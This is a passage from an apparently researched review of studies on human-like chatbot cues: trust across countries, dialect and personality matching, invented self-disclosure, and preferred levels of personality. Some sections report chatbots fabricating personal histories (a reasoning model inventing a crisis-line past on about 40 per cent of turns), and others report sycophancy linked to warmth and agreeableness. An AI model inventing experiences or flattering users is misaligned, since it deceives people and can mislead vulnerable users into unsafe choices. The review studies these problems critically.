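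Schimmelpfennig and colleagues explain the result by competence. They argue that people trust a machine they think can help them, and the cues did not make the chatbot seem more capable. Kadambi and colleagues also found that trust depended far more on competence than on warmth. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review from 2026, describes mixed results from factorial experiments on human-like qualities. In one, giving explanations in a human-like form did not affect trust. In another, describing an AI in human terms affected whether people took its advice, but only once the analysis accounted for how competent the AI seemed.

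However, the trust game is a poor guide to whether people will believe a chatbot. *Why we believe chatbots* defines trust in a chatbot as willingness to accept and act on its output without checking it. A player in the trust game has no output to check and is counting on the partner's generosity. The student who asks Maya about a sedative needs the answer to be correct, and she could believe it even if she thought Maya was greedy.

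The instructions also made generosity hard to expect. The researchers told participants that the AI aimed to maximise its own points, and a partner with that aim has no reason to return any. It is informative that a warm manner did not overcome this warning, but the same manner could have more influence on people who have not been warned.

The conversations were also brief, harmless chats about subjects like cooking. In the experiment by Liao and Sundar, a more conversational health assistant made false medical claims more credible. The two findings are compatible because they concern different cues, subjects and kinds of trust. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues warn that their results may not apply when people seek medical or financial advice. All four versions ran on GPT-4o, which is sociable even when told to be plain. A larger difference between versions, a voice or months of use might produce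 effects that five minutes of text did not.

### Brazil and Japan

The average effect of the cues on trust was zero. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues favour the explanation that the cues raise trust in some countries and lower it in others, rather than having no effect anywhere. In Brazil, people who used a more human-like chatbot were keener to use it again, engaged with it more, were more likely to see it as a potential friend and reported more trust. In Japan, people who used the version with human presentation alone were less keen to use it again, less likely to see it as a friend and less trusting than users of the plain version.

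The contrast is weaker than it sounds. The Japanese result comes only from the version that combined a name, an emoji and an informal tone with businesslike content, so it does not show that Japanese users reject warmth. The most human-like version also did not seem significantly more human to Japanese users, though it did to people in Brazil, Germany and the United States. The informal tone may explain the result. Japanese verb endings mark how polite a speaker is being, so a chatbot that drops the polite forms with a stranger can sound rude in a way that "Hi, I'm Alex" does not in English. The mismatch between human-looking presentation and impersonal talk may itself put people off, since that combination also did badly in experiments by Tsai and Chuan in Taiwan and by Jang and colleagues in South Korea.

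Chance is another possible explanation. Each country had only about 100 people per version, enough to detect a *d* of 0.40 reliably but not a smaller one. The margin of error for one country is nearly 0.3. Even if the cues had the same effect everywhere, the highest and lowest of the six estimates would typically differ by about 0.36. There were also 162 possible comparisons between the plain version and the three more human-like ones, across nine measures of engagement and trust in six countries, and about eight of those would be statistically significant by luck.

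Luck could explain the result in Brazil even though several measures changed together. People who enjoy a chatbot also tend to say they trust it, so one unusually contented group of 100 would raise all these measures at once. A better test would directly compare the effects in Brazil and Japan, using a prediction made beforehand and several hundred people per version. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues describe their country comparisons as exploratory and not meant to settle what happens in any one country. They wrote a plan for the second study in advance but never formally registered it because of an upload problem.

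The evidence that human-like cues need not raise trust is therefore much stronger than the evidence that culture decides when they do. The paper's policy advice, to avoid "universal restrictions" and adapt the rules to each culture, relies on the weaker claim. That advice would also suit a company that sells chatbots, and all four authors worked at Google during the research.

### Other comparisons between countries

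Other research makes it hard to describe Japan as either fond or wary of machines. Japan was among the four countries that gave GPT-4o the lowest ratings for human-likeness, even though a common argument holds that people there are readier to see a machine as human because Japanese traditions attribute spirits to objects.

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, compared Japan with the United States using a trust game. The first player could take 30 points for each player or leave the decision to the second player, who could give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. When the second player was an AI, 79 per cent of Japanese participants and 78 per cent of Americans trusted it with the decision.

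In Japan, 56 per cent of people repaid the AI after it had trusted them, against 34 per cent in the United States, although Americans were just as willing as the Japanese to repay another person. Players who cheated the AI, in this game or a similar one, also felt more guilt in Japan (2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, against 0.7). Culture was therefore associated with how people treated the AI, but not with how much they trusted it. The AI had no name, face or manner of speaking, so the experiment concerns attitudes to machines in general rather than human-like cues. Another limitation is that the American data came from an earlier study.

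PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* describes two studies by Folk, Wu and Heine with 1,659 people. In the first, 675 students in Canada imagined a conversation with a chatbot. Those with an East Asian background expected to enjoy it more, relative to a conversation with a person, than those with a European background. They were also less uncomfortable with the idea of someone else bonding with a chatbot. The blog New Savanna (2025), which reproduces the paper's abstract, attributes these differences to how readily each group sees human traits in machines.

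The low ratings that GPT-4o received in Japan and South Korea are hard to reconcile with that explanation. However, imagining a chatbot differs from using one, and someone who is open to befriending machines in principle can still find a particular program mechanical. The United States and Germany were also among the four countries with the lowest ratings, so the results do not divide simply between East and West.

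Culture may matter more for particular cues. *Mental health chatbots face a cultural divide over emoji use* (Petrova, 2026) reports an experiment in which Jihye Lee and colleagues showed 394 Americans and 401 Chinese people written conversations between ChatGPT and someone with anxiety or depression. Emojis lowered the Americans' opinion of the information. When the user in the conversation had shared painful feelings, emojis also made Americans less willing to use the service themselves. A longer exchange with follow-up questions raised their ratings on every measure, which is consistent with the importance people in ten countries gave to conversational flow.

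None of these changes affected the Chinese ratings. But those ratings were often already at the top of the scale, so a small preference could have gone unnoticed. The researchers had also translated ChatGPT's English answers into Chinese instead of using the longer answers it naturally gives in Chinese. The experiment shows that emojis can lower American readers' ratings of a chatbot in a serious conversation, but it is weaker evidence that Chinese readers are indifferent to them.

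Some attitudes hardly differ between China and the United States. Zhang, Jing and Gu (2026), in *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?*, found that people in both countries trusted AI less than they trusted those close to them, but more than they trusted distant people. Country is also a rough measure of culture, since speakers of different dialects within one country may want different things from a chatbot.

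### The task and the user's expertise

Two people from the same country can also react differently because their goals or knowledge differ. *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (2026) compares three assistant personalities, called Titan, Neptune and Europa, on different tasks. Titan did best for planning a trip, where users valued its prompting and follow-up questions. Neptune did best for comparing products and Europa for health questions, where people wanted to verify the answers. People's trust in an assistant and willingness to delegate to it depended on the pairing of personality and task. The study was small and the result only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.037), so the general finding that the best personality varies by task is more convincing than the specific ranking of the three assistants.

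Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, examined users' expertise. They had 1,256 people, over 90 per cent of them in the United States, ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. The researchers randomly varied three cues: a photograph of a man or a picture of a computer, the name "David" or a bot number, and a friendly or a machine-like way of writing. After receiving a recommendation, participants rated how human-like the chatbot seemed, how much they trusted its ability and goodwill, how risky it would be to follow the advice, and how much they themselves knew about finance.

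The friendly writing raised human-likeness by 0.29 points out of 7 and the photograph by 0.20, while the name made no difference. None of the cues significantly changed either kind of trust, but people who saw the chatbot as more human-like trusted it more, whichever version they had used. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also found that their cues did not raise trust overall, but that people who perceived more humanity in the chatbot reported more trust.

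One explanation is that people who like a chatbot rate it highly on everything, so ratings of human-likeness and trust rise together without the first causing the second. Another is that seeming human does increase trust, but the cues changed that impression too little for the effect to show. In the investment study, the most human-like version scored 0.57 points higher for human-likeness than the most machine-like one. Each point of human-likeness was associated with 0.22 points more trust in the chatbot's ability. If that link were causal, the full set of cues would raise this trust by about 0.12 points, or a *d* of about 0.14. With about 157 people per version, the study would usually fail to detect an effect of that size.

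The link between human-likeness and perceived risk varied with how much people thought they knew. The table shows the change in perceived risk associated with each extra point of human-likeness, for people one standard deviation below and above the average in self-rated knowledge.

| Self-rated knowledge | Trust in the chatbot's ability | Perceived risk, through that trust | Perceived risk, direct link |
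|---|---|---|---|
| Low (2.3 out of 7) | +0.25 | −0.09 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| High (5.6 out of 7) | +0.17 | −0.06 | +0.16 |

People who knew little thought a chatbot was more able when it seemed human, and so saw its advice as a little safer. This effect was weaker among people who thought they knew a lot, and overall they saw the advice as riskier when the chatbot seemed more human. Reani and colleagues suggest that experts may read friendliness as a sign of salesmanship or a lack of rigour. They recommend giving novices more explanation and experts a more formal manner with more evidence.

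Across all participants, each extra point of human-likeness went with 0.08 points more perceived risk. The paper's summary stresses that human-likeness lowers perceived risk through trust, but the direct link with higher risk outweighed this. The evidence that novices and experts differ is stronger for trust than for risk. In the main analysis, the direct link between human-likeness and risk did not vary significantly with knowledge. In other versions of the analysis, the result was close to the significance threshold, sometimes on one side and sometimes on the other.

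Self-rated knowledge reflects confidence as well as expertise, and the researchers did not compare laypeople with finance professionals. They also asked participants how risky the advice seemed but did not have them invest money. A novice who feels safer with "David" may be right to, if the recommendation is sound. To find out whether a human-like manner misleads novices more than experts, researchers would have to give both groups good and bad investment advice and record which advice they follow.

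## Whether a chatbot gains by talking like its user

If people react differently to the same chatbot, a developer could give each person one that resembles them. Maya could adopt the nervous student's slang, sound as worried as the student does, or claim to have dreaded the same kind of talk. Each cue could make the chatbot more relatable.

The case for chatbots that talk like their users rests on the similarity-attraction hypothesis, which holds that people like others who resemble them. Friends and couples often share beliefs, interests and personality traits, and some early experiments found that people also prefer machines that resemble them. *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which people felt more attracted to a computer when its dominant or submissive language matched their own character.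 If the hypothesis holds for chatbots, users should feel closer to one that talks as they do.

Critics reply that a chatbot can only imitate its user's way of speaking. A way of speaking often comes from growing up in a community, and a person who borrows it without that history may seem to be mocking or appropriating it. Because a chatbot never has that history, these critics expect imitation to make it seem less authentic and users to like it less.

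### Speaking the user's dialect

Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, tested the effect of imitation on two groups of Americans. One group consisted of 498 Black speakers of African American English, which has its own grammar and pronunciation. The other consisted of 487 LGBTQ+ people who used queer slang, which is closer to standard English. Members of both groups had to use their variety often and understand it well to take part. The experiment went as follows:

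1. Participants watched a video of less than a minute, showing either people passing basketballs or a card trick.
2. They faced ten questions about small details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. Other people had already rated the questions as difficult, so participants had good reason to want help.
3. For each question, they saw the opening words of a chatbot's answer and chose either to use that answer or to work it out themselves.
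4. They rated the chatbot, repeated the task with the other video and a second chatbot, and said which of the two they preferred.

One chatbot used standard English and the other used the participant's own variety. For example, "Of course, I'm fairly certain it's" became "Fa sho, kinda certain it's" in African American English, and "Hi there, I'm somewhat confident it's" became "Hi diva, I'm somewhat confident it's" in queer slang. The researchers had prepared these openings and ended each one before the answer, so participants could judge only the wording. Participants expected to win points for using right answers and lose points for using wrong ones, but nobody kept score.

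The main analysis covers the 399 speakers of African American English and 406 users of queer slang who recognised both styles as intended. The table shows which chatbot did better on each measure, with Cohen's *d* in brackets.

| Measure | Speakers of African American English | Users of queer slang |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance (answers accepted) | Standard (0.12) | No clear difference (0.08) |
| Trust | Standard (0.19) | No clear difference (0.03) |
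| Satisfaction | Standard (0.20) | No clear difference (0.07) |
| Lower frustration | Standard (0.22) | Standard (0.25) |
| Social presence | No clear difference (0.06) | Slang (0.23) |
| Preference | Standard (0.44) | No clear difference (0.01) |

Basoah and colleagues predicted that the familiar language variety would do better on every measure. It did so in only one of the twelve comparisons, where users of queer slang felt more social presence.

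Most of the differences are small. For example, speakers of African American English accepted 72.0 per cent of the standard chatbot's answers and 68.4 per cent of the other's. Their preference was much clearer, with 70 per cent choosing the standard chatbot.

The evidence is too weak to conclude that users of queer slang relied more on the standard chatbot, although, according to the paper's abstract, both groups did. These users accepted 71.2 per cent of the standard chatbot's answers and 68.7 per cent of the slang chatbot's, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about nine times in a hundred (*p* = 0.09). The experiment also doesn't show that the size of the gap differs between the groups, since 2.5 points is so close to the other group's 3.5.

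### Why people liked or disliked the imitation

Participants also explained their preferences in their own words. Speakers of African American English most often described the standard chatbot as easy to understand (15.6 per cent of comments) or formal (11.6 per cent). Some thought the dialect chatbot sounded like a joke or bad English, and one disliked the idea of an AI using the dialect, "especially if it is being programmed by someone who isn't Black". Others enjoyed it, including one who wrote that "her answers felt more like me talking".

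Users of queer slang were more enthusiastic. Almost a third of their comments expressed positive feelings about the slang chatbot, such as "I enjoy being called diva!" But 7 per cent complained of exaggeration, and one participant said that "even people who use LGBTQ slang don't talk like that constantly". These comments help explain how the chatbot could raise both social presence and frustration. It may have felt like company at first but become tiresome after saying "Yasss queen!" three times in ten questions.

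Basoah and colleagues think many speakers of African American English saw the imitation as an intrusion into Black culture. They suggest the reaction was stronger in this group because people usually learn African American English from their families but pick up queer slang later in life. The comments only partly support this explanation. The researchers labelled 1.4 per cent of comments from speakers of African American English as calling the imitation disrespectful, compared with 5.3 per cent from users of queer slang. Speakers of African American English wrote far more often about clarity and formality. Those reasons may still reflect prejudice, since schools and employers have long treated standard English as the only correct kind.

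The poor quality of the imitation may also have mattered. GPT-4 wrote the African American English phrases, and the researchers kept those that at least four out of five raters recognised as such, but the raters could come from any background. One of the phrases they kept was "Yo, I'm kinda sure it be". In African American English, "be" in this position usually describes something habitual, so it is an odd way to name the colour of a watch in one video. For the slang, GPT-4 imitated RuPaul and other celebrities, which may explain why some people found it exaggerated.

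The version in African American English also changed how confident the chatbot sounded. In earlier research that Basoah and colleagues drew on, people accepted 64 per cent of answers that began "I'm fairly certain" but only 36 per cent of those that began "I'm somewhat confident". Changing "fairly certain" to "kinda certain" could therefore reduce reliance by itself. The slang version changed only the greeting, so it is a fairer test of style. The experiment is better evidence against clumsy imitation than against a chatbot that uses a dialect well.

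Both chatbots used warm phrases, such as "I'd be happy to help" in standard English, although the paper's discussion describes the standard chatbot as lacking human-like cues. The experiment compared two friendly chatbots that spoke differently, so it cannot show whether friendliness itself increases or reduces reliance. It also cannot measure over-reliance, because participants never saw an answer that was right or wrong.

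### Matching the user's personality

Copying someone's personality may cause less offence than copying a dialect, because no community has a special claim to being shy or talkative. Castiello and colleagues tested personality copying in three experiments with about 100 people each. Participants, who knew they were talking to AI, chatted with two versions of a GPT-4 model, called Pat and Alex, and judged whether they would get along with each one if it were a real person. They then rated six statements, such as "I enjoyed our conversation" and "I felt that we are similar", and the researchers combined the ratings into a closeness score from −2 to +2.

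In the third experiment, participants completed a questionnaire about five broad traits, including extroversion and agreeableness. One version of the chatbot then imitated their scores and the other the exact opposite. People felt closer to the version that matched them (*d* = 0.57), and 64 per cent rated it higher.

The preference for a matching chatbot over an opposite one is less convincing evidence that similarity helps than it looks. Most people describe themselves as fairly agreeable, so their opposite is disagreeable. The matching chatbot sent many more positive messages (*d* = 1.0) and fewer negative ones (*d* = 0.74), and people may have preferred it because it was more pleasant. Consistent with this, agreeable people favoured the matching version most strongly, and no trait predicted a preference for the opposite one. A fairer experiment would compare a chatbot matched to the participant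 with one matched to another participant.

The first two experiments avoid this problem because everyone met the same two personalities. In the first, people on average felt closer to a calm chatbot than to an anxious one (0.61 against −0.20). But the more anxious they were, the closer they felt to the anxious chatbot (a correlation of 0.30), while their anxiety was not clearly related to how close they felt to the calm one. In the second, extroverts felt closer than introverts did to an extroverted chatbot (0.28), but introverts did not feel especially close to an introverted one. Castiello and colleagues suggest that calmness and introversion are hard to convey in a short chat.

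The closeness score also somewhat favours matching, because two of its six statements are about whether the chatbot seemed similar or different. But in the third experiment, people were also more willing to chat again with the version that matched them. UX Magazine reports that the AI company OneReach.ai partly funded the research through a fellowship and that one author advises the company, so an independent replication would be valuable.

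Feeling closer to a chatbot is not always good for the user. People wrote more negative messages to the anxious chatbot than to the calm one (*d* = 0.50), and the difference was larger among more anxious people. If Maya copied the student's worry, the student might feel understood but also become more worried. UX Magazine warns that a system designed to maximise rapport could learn to copy users' worry without anyone intending it.

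A smaller study, *Can LLMs and humans be friends?* (Hong, Choi and colleagues, 2025), found that matching could reduce closeness. Twenty-nine young South Koreans discussed 33 increasingly personal questions with GPT-4o, believing that their partner was human. The chatbot's persona had traits, values and interests that were the same as the participant's, opposite or neutral. People felt closer to an opposite persona than to a matching one. One participant complained that a matching persona seemed to take answers from the questionnaire and keep "repeating it back to me".

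With only about ten people per persona, this result could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues ran a second study with 53 people and had the chatbot revise its replies to sound more casual and less indiscriminately sympathetic. Closeness did not differ significantly between the personas. Whether participants knew they were talking to an AI also made no detectable difference. Nearly a fifth of those with a matching or neutral persona found its empathy excessive, but no one with an opposite persona made this complaint. People may therefore like a chatbot with a similar temperament but dislike it when it echoes them.

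Closeness grew during the conversation in both studies, rising from 2.27 to 3.52 on a seven-point scale in the first. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the gradual exchange of personal information, known as self-disclosure. But they had no comparison group that spent the same time on trivial questions, so people may have warmed to the chatbot simply because they had talked to it for longer.

### Claiming the user's experience

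When a chatbot called Maya says "I used to dread speaking in front of my class too", it is claiming to have a past as well as copying the user's way of talking. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* provides the best evidence that such claims create closeness. Americans discussed their career worries with one of three randomly assigned versions of a GPT-4o chatbot, and the researchers analysed 170 conversations.

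One version of the chatbot disclosed nothing about itself. Another made brief, generic remarks, such as that it admired cardiology. The third used what the person said in a preliminary chat to create five personas who had faced a similar worry, and the person picked one. One persona was a 26-year-old computer science graduate who had struggled to get into AI research. The table shows the average ratings out of 7.

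| Rating | No self-disclosure | Generic remarks | Shared worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the user | 4.19 | 4.24 | 5.75 |
| Bond with the chatbot | 2.89 | 3.25 | 4.26 |
| Engagement | 4.57 | 4.92 | 5.56 |
| Wish to talk again | 4.15 | 4.03 | 4.82 |

Generic remarks made little difference, but a story about the user's own problem made the chatbot seem more relevant and strengthened the bond. The trend across the three versions was statistically significant for every rating in the table except the wish to talk again. People also revealed more 62 per cent of the time after the persona had revealed something personal, compared with 25 per cent after its other messages, though both sides may have become more personal at the same points in the conversation.

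The paper acknowledges that letting people choose a persona may have exaggerated the benefit, because the other two groups had no such choice. The stories also contained advice. One persona claimed to have won a promotion by becoming more visible to senior managers, and a user might value that example whoever it came from. Researchers could separate the effect of the advice from that of the persona by telling the same story about a real person. The questionnaire also had no question about whether the chatbot seemed sincere, so it is unclear from this study whether the extra closeness came with a loss of authenticity.

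A chatbot that invents a promotion also gives its user false evidence that a tactic works. The paper warns that pretending to share an experience could do serious harm in mental health care, where it might create undue trust or discourage people from seeking professional help. *Collective Voice* (2025) studies a chatbot in this setting that plays a mentor who has recovered from an eating disorder. If such a chatbot describes a recovery that never happened, a vulnerable user may follow a method that nobody has tried.

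Models can also invent personal histories without being told to. In *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026), users shared a real experience and invited a reasoning model to do the same. The model made up a life story on about 40 per cent of its turns, claiming, for example, that it had volunteered on a youth crisis line. The paper calls this deception whether or not it harms anyone. It also reports that instructions can stop the behaviour, so developers can prevent most such claims.

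Invented experience does not always win people over. *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026) reports that a robot's self-disclosure during a shared task had the opposite of the effect its designers expected. The robot talked about supposed conversations with other people, and participants may not have accepted this as genuine sharing. One felt that it was "trying to trick me into talking", and another wanted to hear about the robot's own attributes instead. Text chatbots differ from robots, but they too could satisfy that curiosity by truthfully describing how they work.

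A chatbot can also stay honest by telling someone else's story. In the Korean counselling experiment by Jang and colleagues, people felt closer to a faceless chatbot when it described another person's painful experience than when it described the experience as its own. Maya could tell the student how a real speaker overcame stage fright.

### When resemblance helps

Resemblance to the user seems to help most when it concerns the problem they want to discuss. Someone worried about their career can use the story of a person with the same worry, but dialect adds nothing to an answer about the colour of a watch. One participant in the study by Basoah and colleagues similarly wrote that there is "a time and a place" for slang and that a quiz did not feel like one. The same phrases might be more welcome in a relaxed chat.

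The effect may also depend on whether users invited the similarity. The people who received a persona with their own worry had described that worry and picked the persona. The speakers of African American English had written nothing to the chatbot, which used their dialect unprompted. Some may have felt that it was making assumptions about them because they were Black, but they might not mind a chatbot that used the dialect only after they had.

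No experiment has yet separated the effect of letting people choose the chatbot's dialect from the effect of what the conversation is about. Researchers could have fluent speakers write the chatbot's lines, let some participants choose the dialect while assigning it to others, and compare a personal conversation with a factual task. They would also need to measure reliance, because the studies of matched personality and shared worries measured how close people felt to the chatbot but not whether they acted on its advice.

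## How much personality users prefer, and who should set it

Supporters of human-like cues often compare a friendly chatbot with a curt one, while critics often compare a gushing chatbot with a restrained one. Both could be right if people like some personality but not much, and part of their dispute would then be about how much to include. The honesty argument doesn't depend on the amount, because Maya's invented memory of school is false even if it is the only human-like sentence in the reply.

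### Low, medium and high personality

In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai (2026) tested three versions of a GPT-4o chatbot with different amounts of personality. They had 150 American adults plan a day in New York, with fifty people using each version. Participants had ten minutes to choose a neighbourhood, activities and transport and to get a timetable. The chat was text-only, and the chatbot had no portrait.

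One version of the chatbot was low in all of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability), one was medium and one was high. For each trait, the chatbot's instructions included one passage that described its character with adjectives, in sentences beginning with "You", and another that set out a matching style, including tone, word choice and punctuation. The instructions gave the chatbot no life story, so it could show a personality without inventing a past.

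To check the method, Rahman and Desai had GPT-4o fill in personality questionnaires under all 243 combinations of trait levels. Its scores fell within the intended range 92 per cent of the time, and every miss involved a medium setting. This shows that the model described itself as instructed, but it is weaker evidence of how someone choosing a museum perceived it.

The table gives average ratings, except for likeability, which is reported as medians. The last column shows whether the medium version's lead over the high one was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

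| Rating | Scale | Low | Medium | High | Medium significantly above high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 1–5 | 3.88 | 4.31 | 3.82 | Yes |
| Likeability | 1–5 | 4.00 | 4.80 | 4.30 | Yes |
| Human-likeness | 1–5 | 2.82 | 3.48 | 3.06 | No |
| Enjoyment | 1–7 | 4.93 | 5.67 | 5.43 | No |
| Intention to use | 1–7 | 4.31 | 5.26 | 4.58 | No |
| Trust | 1–7 | 5.30 | 5.79 | 5.52 | No |

Rahman and Desai describe the pattern as an inverted U, in which ratings rise with personality and then fall. The rise is well supported, since the medium-personality version scored significantly higher than the low one on all six measures. The evidence for the fall covers only intelligence and likeability, fewer measures than the paper's abstract suggests. On trust, the medium version scored 0.27 points higher than the high one, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, but chance alone would produce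 a gap at least that large about one time in eight. The high and low versions did not differ significantly on any measure.

The experiment could easily have missed a real decline. With 50 people per version and the correction, it could reliably detect only differences of about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more, and the result for intention to use narrowly missed significance. The medium version scored highest on all six measures, but the same people gave all the ratings, so the agreement between measures is weaker evidence than it seems. When Kadambi and colleagues varied warmth separately, its benefits levelled off at the top of the range but did not clearly reverse.

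Participants' comments suggest why the high version lost support. One participant called its personality "exhausting", compared it to "a teenage cheerleader", and said this made the AI less authentic and credible. Others found it great and easy to relate to. The complaints resemble the ratings in Seitz's health experiments, where expressions of sympathy made a chatbot seem warmer but less authentic. However, Rahman and Desai did not measure authenticity, so their evidence on it comes only from participants who chose to comment.

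The better-liked version did not appear to help people plan a trip any better than the other two. Of the 50 people who used it, 41 finished all the planning steps in time, compared with 44 for the low version and 45 for the high one. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

### What the levels changed

The high version was more sociable than the medium one, but also more organised, curious, kind and calm. Rahman and Desai changed these traits together because the traits tend to go together in people, and they acknowledge that they therefore cannot isolate the effect of any one trait. Participants who disliked the high version may have objected to its energy rather than its kindness. The instructions may also have produced more praise and flattery, which they mention as a possible side effect of high agreeableness.

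The medium version's win over the low one is weak evidence that people dislike plain chatbots. The low version is low in agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, so it is meant to be uncooperative, careless and anxious. If a developer deleted Maya's greeting and sympathy, the result would be a plain chatbot that still did its work carefully.

To test the inverted U for warmth, researchers would need to vary only the chatbot's warmth, across more than three levels, and keep its advice the same. They would also need larger groups, since the differences near the top of the range are likely to be small.

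### Whether the personality should match the user's

Moderation might also work because it suits more people. Rahman and Desai gave participants a personality questionnaire with scores from 1 to 5 for each trait, and they counted the low, medium and high versions as 1, 3 and 5. They then calculated how closely each person matched the chatbot:

match = 1 − √(sum of the five squared differences) / √80

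Two personalities can differ by at most 4 on each of the five traits, so the squared differences add up to at most 80. The score is therefore 1 for identical personalities and 0 for opposite ones.

People with a closer match gave higher ratings on all six measures, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.30. But the formula tends to give higher match scores to people who used the medium version, because nobody can be more than 2 points from the middle of the scale, while someone at one end is 4 points from the other. For a person with the participants' average scores, the match is 0.80 with the medium version, 0.62 with the high one and 0.34 with the low one. A close match therefore mostly meant that someone had used the medium version, which people preferred anyway.

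The link mostly disappeared once the researchers controlled for which version each person had used. Adding the match score significantly improved the prediction only for trust (*p* = 0.049), where it explained 2.5 per cent more of the variation. One borderline result among six measures is weak evidence for matching. The earlier studies that Rahman and Desai review also have mixed results. In one, people preferred a character whose personality complemented theirs, and in another, matching a health assistant to its user brought no significant benefit.

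The calculation suggests one possible reason the high version annoyed people. Participants averaged only 2.6 for extraversion, so the high version was much further from them on this trait than on any other. That fits the cheerleader complaint, though the experiment cannot confirm this explanation.

### Letting users set the personality

Developers can let users choose how much personality a chatbot has instead of guessing the right amount. *From Fixed to Flexible* reports a study in which 60 people adjusted a GPT-4.1 chatbot with eight sliders, each running from 1 to 5. The sliders controlled decency, profoundness, vibrancy, engagement, "serviceability" (roughly, helpfulness), subservience, instability and neuroticism. Participants set all eight before each conversation and could then change one slider after every exchange.

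Everyone completed three tasks in random order. In the informational task, they talked through a week with a big deadline that was costing them sleep. In the emotional task, they discussed a nightmare about a giant talking sandwich. In the appraisal task, they considered how to lead a team with one idle member and another with strong, conflicting ideas. The researchers grouped people with similar settings, and the table shows the most common groups at the end of each conversation.

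| Task | Share of participants (per cent) | Traits set high |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | 46.7 | Helpfulness, decency, engagement, vibrancy, profoundness |
| Informational | 38.3 | Helpfulness only |
| Emotional | 58.3 | Helpfulness, profoundness, engagement, decency |
| Appraisal | 58.3 | Helpfulness, decency |

Every group wanted a highly helpful chatbot, but they differed in how lively they wanted it to be. The informational task, which closely resembles the nervous student's request to Maya, is the most revealing. Among people with the same problem, nearly half wanted a lively, sociable partner and almost two-fifths wanted little besides helpfulness, so a developer could not ignore either group.

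The study is less informative about people in real distress. A dream about a sandwich is mild and slightly comic, and someone who had just lost a parent might choose a different manner for the chatbot. The groups are also approximate, because 60 people is a small sample to sort by eight traits. Some participants may have moved the sliders out of curiosity.

Many people apparently could not tell how much personality they wanted until they had seen it. In the emotional task, 63 per cent adjusted the chatbot back and forth in response to its behaviour, for example by starting with high settings and then reducing them. In the appraisal task, 48 per cent kept their settings fairly steady.

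Participants rated their trust in this chatbot at 3.85, compared with 3.57 for AI agents in general before they used it. The paper links the increase to their good experience with the chatbot and its human-like manner. But people can trust a particular chatbot more than AI agents in general for many reasons, such as having just received useful advice from it. The study had no comparison group using a chatbot with a fixed personality, so it cannot show that control over the personality raised trust.

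The sliders were also hard to use. A quarter of participants noticed little effect from moving them, and one found it difficult to imagine how all eight would combine. Some described the chatbot they had configured themselves as unpleasant or "a little rude". Seven people asked for ready-made personalities to start from.

### Three possible defaults

The two studies bear on what a chatbot's default personality should be. One option is a default with few human-like cues. This protects people from flattery and false claims of feeling that they never asked for, and the near tie between DumT and its friendlier original suggests that a plainer tone need not make a chatbot less popular. But people who want sympathy then have to ask for it. In the emotional task, 81 per cent of participants began with a supportive and engaging personality, so a plain default would probably disappoint many people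 who bring a personal problem.

Ratings most directly support a moderate default, at least for a practical task such as planning a trip, but "moderate" is hard to define. In Rahman and Desai's experiment, "medium" means a specific set of instructions given to a specific model, and another model might respond to the same words with far more enthusiasm. They report that GPT-4o, Gemini Flash 2.5, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all rated themselves close to the maximum for agreeableness and openness on questionnaires, and conclude that the industry is pushing chatbots towards the high version. Self-ratings are weak evidence of how those models talked to users, and newer models have replaced these four, but developers can't assume that a model is moderate without instructions.

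Ratings also don't measure accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues found that written instructions to be warm could make models less accurate, so a developer who finds the most popular level of warmth would still need to check how many errors the model makes at that level.

The third option is to let users choose, which would suit both those who wanted a lively partner and those who wanted a quiet assistant. But an adjustable chatbot still needs a default setting, and people who never open the menu will keep it. Users may also choose a setting that harms them. Sad users, for example, might pick the warmest one, although warmth reduced accuracy most with such users in Ibrahim and colleagues' tests. And if turning up a "subservience" slider makes a chatbot agree more readily, the user is changing its honesty as well as its style.

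A chatbot could combine these options by starting with moderate warmth and offering a few plainer and livelier styles, while the developer keeps control of factual accuracy and the willingness to disagree. *From Fixed to Flexible* similarly separates baseline traits that designers should guarantee from traits that users can adjust, but its baseline is engagement, decency and helpfulness. Its evidence supports guaranteeing helpfulness better than engagement, since nearly two-fifths of people in the informational task lowered engagement.

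Rahman and Desai also recommend a medium starting point, but they would have the system adjust itself based on users' edits and reactions. Users would not have to set sliders, but the software would make the decision for them. A system that learns from what pleases people may learn to agree with them, as OpenAI found with the GPT-4o update it withdrew. Rahman and Desai recognise this danger and describe matching as a possible "trust slider". They want users to be able to see and override the adjustments, and suggest chatbots in health or finance might need to match the user less, to preserve some scepticism.

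Neither study compared a fixed personality with an adjustable one. Researchers could randomly assign people a plain chatbot, one with a moderate personality, or one whose style they can choose, then record over several weeks how much they like it and how often they accept its wrong answers.

### What developers have offered

Developers have begun to let users choose a chatbot's personality, though they still set the default. According to *From Fixed to Flexible*, ChatGPT gained selectable personalities when OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. OpenAI promised less sycophancy and fewer unnecessary emojis, and compared the new model to "a helpful friend with PhD-level intelligence". Soon after the release, on 15 August 2025, the company announced the update that made the model warmer. OpenAI reduced some human-like cues and then added others, which suggests that even a developer with a vast number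 of users had trouble finding the right amount.

Other companies offer whole characters, such as Character.ai, which lets people talk with personas based on real or fictional figures like William Shakespeare. Choosing a character can make its fictional past less deceptive, provided that the user understands what they have chosen. A user who picks Shakespeare knows that the memories of Stratford are part of a performance, whereas the nervous student never asked Maya to pretend that it had been to school.

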